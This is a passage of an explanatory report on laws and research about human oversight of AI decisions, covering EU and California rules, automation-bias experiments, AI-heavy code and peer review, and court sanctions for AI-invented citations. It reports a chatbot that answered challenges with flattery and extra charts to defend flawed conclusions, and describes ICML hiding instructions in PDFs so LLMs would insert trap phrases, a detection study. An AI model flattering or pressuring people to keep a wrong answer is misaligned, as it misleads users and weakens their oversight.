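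Apart from the biometric rule, Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do. An employer could buy recruitment software with an excellent override function and train its staff to use it, and the staff could still accept every recommendation. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that the Act presumes almost superhuman overseers, who can monitor, detect, interpret and intervene in systems they may not fully understand. The provision on automation bias seems particularly optimistic, because a person can know about a bias and still have it.

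Nobody can yet judge how Article 14 works in practice, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

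Another part of the package could still change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal also made clear that a contract could justify automation even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would abandon a general ban on fully automated decisions. The member states' governments in the Council of the EU appeared to agree. An early Council draft removed the changes to Article 22's structure, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a draft report by two European Parliament committees largely kept safeguards on automated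 decisions.

The Council agreed its full negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the Council's changes on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Once it does, the two institutions must negotiate a final text with the Commission. Article 22 therefore remains unamended, and a major rewrite looks less likely than it did in late 2025.

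### California's law on firing by software

The final text of California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", forbids employers to "rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or firing someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The rule has the same weakness as Article 22, since an employer could add a manager who clicks "approve".

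A second rule applies when the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output. The employer must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other relevant evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", or the employer can't corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absenteeism. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag as grounds for dismissal.

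A reviewer who checked only the timecards that the software had already analysed would find the same absences and confirm the same mistake. The law permits this because it accepts the system's own data as corroboration. It also doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that litigation will test the phrase's meaning.

SB 947 has stronger rules on proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. If it relied primarily on software, it must also tell the employee so in writing and state that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. If no one did, the statement is false, and the employee has a specific claim to dispute.

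The basic civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager four hours at $50 an hour, it costs $200. On that penalty alone, skipping the review saves money unless the chance of being penalised exceeds 40%. Punitive damages and legal fees can make a court case far more expensive, but employees can't count on their case reaching court. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill let workers sue for damages themselves, while the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

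The law also covers fewer people than its supporters first wanted. A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered independent contractors and almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 covers only employees, so a ride-hailing driver who works as a contractor could lose an account much as Uber's drivers did and have no claim under the law.

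### Deciding what the person is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often put a person into an automated process without deciding what that person should do. They distinguish nine roles. In a corrective role, the person fixes the system's errors, adapts its answers to unusual situations or counters its biases. In a resilience role, the person steps in when the system fails. A person in a justificatory role gives reasons for the decision, and one in a dignitary role protects the dignity of the people it affects. In an accountability role, the person bears the liability or blame (a later section covers professionals who do this). A stand-in serves as proof that someone has acted, or represents human values in the process. A friction role slows the process down, a "warm body" role preserves someone's job, and an interface role helps people deal with the system.

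These roles require very different amounts of influence. A corrective reviewer who never changes a flawed system's answers has failed, but someone in a resilience role may rightly change nothing for years. A driver might value a hearing with a person who listens and explains the decision, even if the outcome stays the same. For a warm-body role, being present is enough. So whether involvement is "meaningful" depends on its purpose, and many of these laws leave that purpose vague. The Amsterdam court's concern that nobody had spoken to the drivers makes sense for two purposes, since a conversation can reveal an error and show respect.

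Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the habit of adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. The initials stand for "men are better at, machines are better at", an old way of dividing work between the two. This is a trap because a combined system has problems that neither part has alone. For instance, a slow reviewer can cancel out the software's speed, while the software's pace leaves the reviewer no time to consider the context. They recommend regulating the whole system, including its design, training and organisation, and cite railways and nuclear reactors as industries where regulators have done this successfully. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

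### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a rule that achieves nothing can still do damage. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Research on how people use algorithms, which the next section examines, leads Green to conclude that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these approaches needs.

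On this account, the rule does damage by helping bad systems win approval. An agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unfair. The policy allows it as long as a person oversees each decision, which reassures the public and the agency. If that person can't correct the algorithm, its faults remain, and a junior employee takes the blame for them.

That argument depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. The rule did harm if the promise of oversight persuaded officials to accept a tool they would have rejected. If they would have bought the tool anyway, a weak check probably did little harm beyond the cost of the reviewer's salary. Green's survey covers what the policies require, so it can't establish how often each case occurs.

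As an alternative, Green proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. This would deal with a bad system before it affected anyone. But an institution can be as powerless as an individual reviewer. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Green's approach is also harder to extend to private companies, which don't normally need public approval for their software.

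A defender of human oversight can accept much of this criticism and still argue that a defined standard with duties to keep evidence is better than none. Article 22 made Uber explain what its risk team did, which it would otherwise have had no reason to do, and a court found the explanation inadequate. Records of overrides, reasons and caseloads could also reveal the failures that Green describes, because a reviewer who approved 5,000 decisions without an objection would stand out. Managers might respond by expecting a few overrides each month for appearances, so an inspector would still need to test reviewers with deliberately flawed cases to find out whether their objections were sensible.

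This reply works well against abolishing oversight rules, but Green doesn't propose that. He demands that agencies test oversight before relying on it, and the reply is weaker against that demand because, when an evidence duty begins only after adoption, people bear the errors while the records accumulate. Few of the rules discussed here have strong evidence duties anyway. The ICO's expectations are guidance, and SB 947 places the burden of proof on employers without specifying what records they must keep.

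### Which wordings demand influence

The table groups the main legal wordings by what they require of the person involved in the decision. The grouping is based on an analysis of the texts, and courts may interpret some of them differently.

| Rule | Key wording | What the person must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Not "based solely on automated processing" | Presence |
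| GDPR Article 22 after the SCHUFA judgment | A lender "draws strongly" on a score | Enough influence that the score doesn't largely settle the outcome |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" | Probably influence, though the Act barely defines it |
| AI Act Article 14, general rule | The overseer can "override or reverse" the output | The power to influence, even if never used |
| AI Act Article 14, biometric matches | Two people have "separately verified and confirmed" | A check by each person, with the power to block |
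| California SB 947, basic rule | Not "rely solely" on the system | Presence |
| California SB 947, when software is the primary basis | The employer must "corroborate the decision" | A check against evidence, with the power to block |

Under wording such as "solely", any human contribution might be enough until a court requires more. "Meaningful" sets a higher standard but doesn't specify how much involvement a firm needs. Rules are easier to enforce when they specify what the reviewer must do and what happens as a result. In California, a reviewer who finds an output misleading removes it from the decision, even if the employer would prefer to keep it. An inspector can ask which evidence the reviewer consulted and what happened after an objection.

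Even these rules can't guarantee that reviewers influence the decision, because a reviewer who looks at the evidence may see what the software led them to expect. None of the laws in the table requires reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the software's output.

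## Whether people who review AI advice still judge for themselves

Measuring how far a recommendation swayed a reviewer requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided without it. Experimenters can estimate this by giving people similar cases with and without AI advice, and can choose in advance when the advice will be wrong. Many participants in these experiments accepted wrong answers, even though most had nothing to gain by faking and some were experts. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision software.

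### How often people follow wrong advice

The review article *Augmentation or erosion* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

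The AI product didn't exist, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how well any real system works. It also gave them wrong advice far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate.

Experience gave better protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readings, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced group.

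Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested members of the public and university participants on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

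The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, counting puzzles where people left the chatbot closed. If it had no effect on those puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the ones where people consulted it. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

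The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, but this matters little because the researchers chose its answers. Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from using a tool for part of a task while continuing to reason. They accept that surrender can be sensible if the machine is statistically better.

### Why reviewers stop checking

A reviewer who sees the advice first starts with an answer to accept or reject, which is a different task from working one out. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), at a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 early-stage innovations should advance. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), describes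 them as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with written reasons.

According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators who saw the AI's advice agreed with it about 75% of the time, while people who hadn't seen it reached the same answer 54% of the time. If both figures are right, the advice changed roughly one decision in five.

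Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports from a newer version of the paper that recommendations without reasons improved the evaluators' decisions, measured against those of an independent expert panel. Adding written reasons made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but removed the improvement. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection, and evaluators turned down more ideas that the panel wanted to advance. In their 2025 abstract, Lane and colleagues had reported that both kinds of advice led to better decisions than unaided screening, so the finding that reasons cancel the benefit needs replication.

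An explanation is more likely to help someone reviewing an AI's answer when it makes checking much easier than doing the task, for example by pointing to the one line in a contract that settles the question. Laws and company policies often treat explanations as a safeguard because a reviewer who can see the reasoning should be able to find its flaws. But a language model can write plausible reasons for a wrong answer, and checking them takes work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's reading-comprehension answer either by examining its summary and explanation or by doing the task themselves. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the AI's answer.

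People also avoid mental effort more generally. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies that found this tendency across many kinds of tasks and participants. Disagreeing usually takes more effort than agreeing, because the reviewer needs an alternative and may have to defend it.

A chatbot can make its advice harder to reject. State of AI, a website that summarises research, describes a field study of more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a language model's flawed answer, it often produced extra charts, flattery and authoritative-sounding comparisons to support the same conclusion. A consultant who still disagreed then had more to rebut.

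Reviewers are less motivated to make this effort when errors are rare. Dratsch and colleagues used only ten correct suggestions to build trust in an imaginary product. A good real system might give thousands of correct suggestions before its first serious mistake, and by then a careful reviewer would have spent many hours confirming that it was right.

Even a conscientious reviewer may work faster with AI and make different mistakes as a result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, two radiologists' average reading time per exam fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI support. Their sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell by 7%, while their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose by 28%. The images included far more cancers than ordinary screening would, so these figures can't show whether this tradeoff would benefit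 patients.

### When AI produces more than people can review

Software companies provide the best field evidence on workload because their systems record every review. A programmer normally submits a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

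The company reached the target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

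The table converts these rounded percentages into approximate quantities, taking 100 pull requests in early 2025 as the starting point.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more code than before, so they hadn't simply given up. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many silently. Silent approvals aren't always passive, but the passive ones look the same in the log as the others.

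Reviewers also scrutinized AI-written code specifically. After the mandate, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, once He and colleagues adjusted for size. These changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

The expected damage didn't appear in the company's figures. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps much of the lost human review had caught few problems, or the automated reviewers caught the same problems. But these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so harm may still appear later. The company is also an unusual case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

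Public code repositories show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, both before and after AI agents arrived. The typical rate for pull requests with traces of AI was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once, the rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools came into use, and later fell below 30%. Because the rate was already low, AI can't explain all of the difference.

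Reviewers increasingly use AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the requests they reviewed were valid. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of code pushed people to adopt AI for review. A developer may now rely on one system's explanation to judge another system's code, which leaves even fewer points at which the developer could form an independent opinion.

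### AI-written peer reviews

In scientific peer review, researchers judge whether other researchers' papers deserve publication. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, let reviewers for its 2026 meeting use AI to improve their writing if they disclosed it. A review written entirely by AI could violate the conference's code of ethics, because the reviewer would be presenting AI output as their own opinion.

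Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran AI-detection software on the conference's peer reviews. The software classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* gives the total number of reviews as 75,800, which is consistent with the 21% figure.

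Pangram, which makes the software, tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged none of them as fully AI-generated. Even at the company's general false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have wrongly flagged about eight of the 75,800 reviews. Emi does not say how many AI-written reviews the software missed, so the true share could be higher.

The 2022 reviews can't show whether reviewers asked AI for an opinion or had it turn their rough notes into polished prose, a distinction that matters more for human judgment. Emi argues that many reviewers let AI make the judgment, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and rewording alone shouldn't change a score. That is suggestive, but reviewers who use AI heavily may also be more lenient or more hurried than others.

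Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, adds that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. He also expects AI reviews to crowd out human ones within a few rounds because they are easier to produce. ICLR responded by holding reviewers responsible for whatever an AI wrote for them and announcing penalties for those who broke its rules.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a trap for reviewers who broke its rules on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Each reviewer worked under a policy that either banned LLMs or allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to accept the ban.

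The organisers hid text in each submitted PDF that instructed an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. This exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. A person checked every case. The organisers deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs for more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who had been required to review as a condition of submission.

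Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. Missed cases were probably much more common. The hidden instructions worked in over 80% of tests on most models, but the method was publicly known for almost the entire review period, and reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the output. The 1% can't be compared with ICLR's 21% because it excludes everyone who had permission to use LLMs and, among the rest, includes mainly those who were careless.

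Being caught also doesn't prove that a reviewer had no opinion of their own, and the organisers didn't claim that it did. They enforced a promise not to use LLMs, which is easier than enforcing a requirement that reviewers think for themselves. A critic quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* objects that such traps put too much blame on reviewers and leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved. If a conference has too few willing experts for the papers it receives, punishing some of them won't fix the shortage.

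### What might keep reviewers thinking

Asking reviewers to write down an answer before they see the AI's would keep the advice from shaping their first opinion and record how often it changed their minds. But people can still abandon a sound first opinion too easily. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and then reassessed them. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. Those who changed only their confidence did so mainly because they trusted the AI.

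Judging first also gives up much of the time that AI saves. An employer could require it for a random tenth of cases. This would produce useful data and help reviewers keep some of their skill. Cramer, in *AI's impact on cognitive ability*, reports on an MIT study in which people who relied on AI to identify false news became less able to do so alone.

Limits on caseload would help reviewers who want to check but don't have time, but may do little for the others. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy fell, but people with unlimited time still adopted 74.6% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about the same as the 72.3% among those under time pressure. A strict limit also restricts output. If the software company had kept reviewing the same share of its code, with the same caseload per reviewer, its output could have grown only as fast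 as its pool of reviewers.

Combining rewards with immediate feedback worked better. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to reject its advice. Even so, they adopted over half of the wrong answers. Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it's unclear which mattered more.

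Few workplaces can tell a reviewer immediately whether a decision was correct. Yin, Su and Li propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. This avoids the problem, but an employer would need a fair number of planted cases. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, a range too wide to justify a dismissal or a promotion.

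### Why more overrides can mean worse decisions

The third experiment shows why counting how often reviewers override the AI can mislead an employer or regulator who wants to measure independent judgment. The table applies the experiment's rejection rates to 10,000 AI answers, first with an AI that is often wrong and then with a much better one.

| Reviewers | AI wrong in 30% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
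|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | Reject 600 wrong answers and 868 right ones | Reject 40 wrong answers and 1,215 right ones |
| Reward and feedback | Reject 1,269 wrong answers and 546 right ones | Reject 85 wrong answers and 764 right ones |

With the better AI, the rewarded reviewers override fewer answers than the unrewarded ones (849 compared with 1,255) but catch twice as many errors. Both groups make the results worse, because they reject far more right answers than wrong ones. The table isn't a forecast, since people would probably override the AI less often if they knew it was nearly always right.

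Overriding an AI's answers can improve accuracy only if the reviewer is sufficiently more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one. When the AI errs in 2% of cases, it gives 49 right answers for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to reject a given wrong answer as a given right one. When it errs in 30% of cases, the reviewer need only be a little over twice as likely. Both thresholds assume that the reviewer replaces every rejected wrong answer with the correct one, and they would be higher otherwise.

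Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, an analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments, from 2020 to 2023, used much weaker systems than today's. As AI improves, people and AI together will probably do worse than the AI alone on more decisions, unless reviewers become much more selective about when they object.

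An employer can measure that selectivity by planting right answers as well as wrong ones and counting how often reviewers object to the right ones. This works for loan defaults or tumours, where the correct answer eventually becomes known, but it is much harder for peer review or a contest between new ideas. In the MIT Solve experiment, the standard was the opinion of an expert panel, so an evaluator who saw promise in an idea the panel had rejected was counted as wrong.

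## Lawyers, judges and arbitrators who answer for their decisions

Courts mostly let lawyers work as they like and hold whoever signs a document responsible for its contents. A lawyer who expects to be punished for a bad filing has a reason to check it, so nobody needs to measure how carefully the lawyer reviewed an AI's answer. This approach depends on someone noticing bad filings.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

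Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every written motion and similar paper in a US federal civil case. The signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the filing has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a non-frivolous case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Losing an argument does not in itself break the rule. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) noted in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that judges may sanction signers who fall below these standards.

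Judges seldom look into whether a lawyer made a "reasonable inquiry" unless the filing itself seems wrong. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Judge Katherine Polk Failla held that, even on his own account, he "would still have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them". By that standard, a lawyer who cites 60 real cases without reading them also breaks the rule, but a judge would have no reason to look into it.

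### Sanctions since *Mata v. Avianca*

In the first widely publicised case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that guess naive.

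Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of such decisions. It held about 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

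Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the US lawyer cases, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These figures include both fines and orders to pay the other side's fees. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases.

Some courts have gone much further. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that Alabama's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal because invented material left it with "nothing to review". It also reports that a California judge sanctioned a supervising partner who had never read a brief his associate prepared with an AI research tool. In *Flycatcher*, Failla entered judgment against the lawyer's client, who had signed nothing, and months later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

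### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

If cases continued at their pace up to October, the 2026 count of US lawyer cases would reach about 465, 2.25 times the 2025 figure. The count depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how often those filings contain errors, and how often courts notice the errors and write about them, so the increase doesn't prove that lawyers have become more careless. If lawyers' use of AI doubled and the chance of detection rose by half, the error rate per AI-assisted filing fell by about a quarter. If use rose by half and detection stayed the same, the error rate also rose by half.

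Nobody seems to have the figures to settle this. The Administrative Office does not systematically track AI-related sanctions nationwide, and Charlotin warns that his database covers only some fake citations. Detection has probably improved, since judges and opposing lawyers now look for fakes and Charlotin has built an automated checker. Sanctions have plainly not ended the problem, but they may have reduced the rate. They didn't deter the *Flycatcher* lawyer, who submitted another nonexistent case while the judge was deciding whether to punish him for earlier ones.

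### Why invented citations are easy to catch

A citation names a public document, so anyone with a legal database can look it up in minutes, and the opposing side has a strong motive to do so. Lawyers cannot reasonably disagree about whether a case exists. A fake citation also shows that nobody read the case before citing it, because it was never decided.

Other errors take more work to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Because courts had noticed all of these errors, the true share of subtler mistakes is probably higher. A client may lose after a lawyer adopts an AI's mediocre legal strategy without thinking about it, but the loss alone doesn't reveal this, since many clients lose even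 when their lawyers think hard.

The deterrent also weakens as AI improves. Suppose checking a brief costs $500 of a lawyer's time, courts catch half of all invented citations, and getting caught costs the lawyer $10,000 in penalties and lost business. The table shows what happens as invented citations become rarer.

| Unchecked briefs with an invented citation | Average loss per unchecked brief | Loss per caught error at which checking pays |
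|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 50 | $100 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 500 | $10 | $500,000 |

Checking is worth its cost only in the first row. Courts could raise penalties to compensate, but most judges would consider a $500,000 fine for one bad citation grossly unfair. The harm from unchecked briefs also falls, so a client might reasonably prefer a cheaper lawyer who doesn't check. The penalty would then no longer give the lawyer much reason to read the cases.

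Current tools may still be some way from that point. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems, even though these systems retrieve real documents before answering. But software can remove invented citations by looking each one up, even if the underlying AI is no more reliable. The library also mentions a new Florida rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers could increasingly leave that check to software too. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit goes further and requires a lawyer to personally read every authority, but if an authority exists, the court can't easily tell whether anyone read it.

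### Judges who issued AI errors

Rule 11 doesn't cover a judge's own orders. The usual remedy for a bad order is an appeal. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after the parties pointed out errors.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case, *In re CorMedix*, on 30 June. Three weeks later, a defence lawyer wrote a letter identifying mistakes in it. Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both his chambers and the school. Someone then put an early draft of the opinion on the court's public record before the usual review.

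Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order on 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants who had not been sued, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that it was an early draft that had not been reviewed. He did not explain how the unreviewed draft came to be issued under his authority.

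The Fifth Circuit appeals court was harsher on Wingate than he had been on himself. In October 2026, fifteen months after the original order, it called that order a "botch job", overturned an injunction he had issued later in the case, and sent the case to a different judge, as the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reported. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the court's remark that the judge, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law.

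Judges seem to face lighter consequences than lawyers. In a Georgia case from May 2026 listed in Charlotin's database, a prosecutor and a judge were both involved in using fabricated citations. The state's Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The court also vacated the trial court's order, but the database entry lists no penalty for the judge.

### Current rules for judges

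US federal judges received interim guidance on AI in July 2025. According to the Administrative Office, it cautions them against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that they independently verify all AI output, and reminds them that they remain accountable. The guidance is advisory, and the courts never published it. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that it is one of 30 recommendations prepared by the judiciary's AI task force and that more may follow within a year. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that the judiciary's attempt to write formal rules for AI in litigation was close to being shelved by November 2026.

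Individual judges therefore set much of the policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. Most of those who replied had used AI for court work. *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (Thomsen) reported that about a third allowed it in their chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy. With so few replies, these shares may not hold for all federal judges.

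England and Wales have a clearer public standard in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the statement's rule that AI "must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace a judge's reasoning. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

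Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023 and said that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. That is a sensible test for judges to apply to themselves, but a reader of the judgment can't tell whether the judge met it.

### Arbitrators and *LaPaglia v. Valve*

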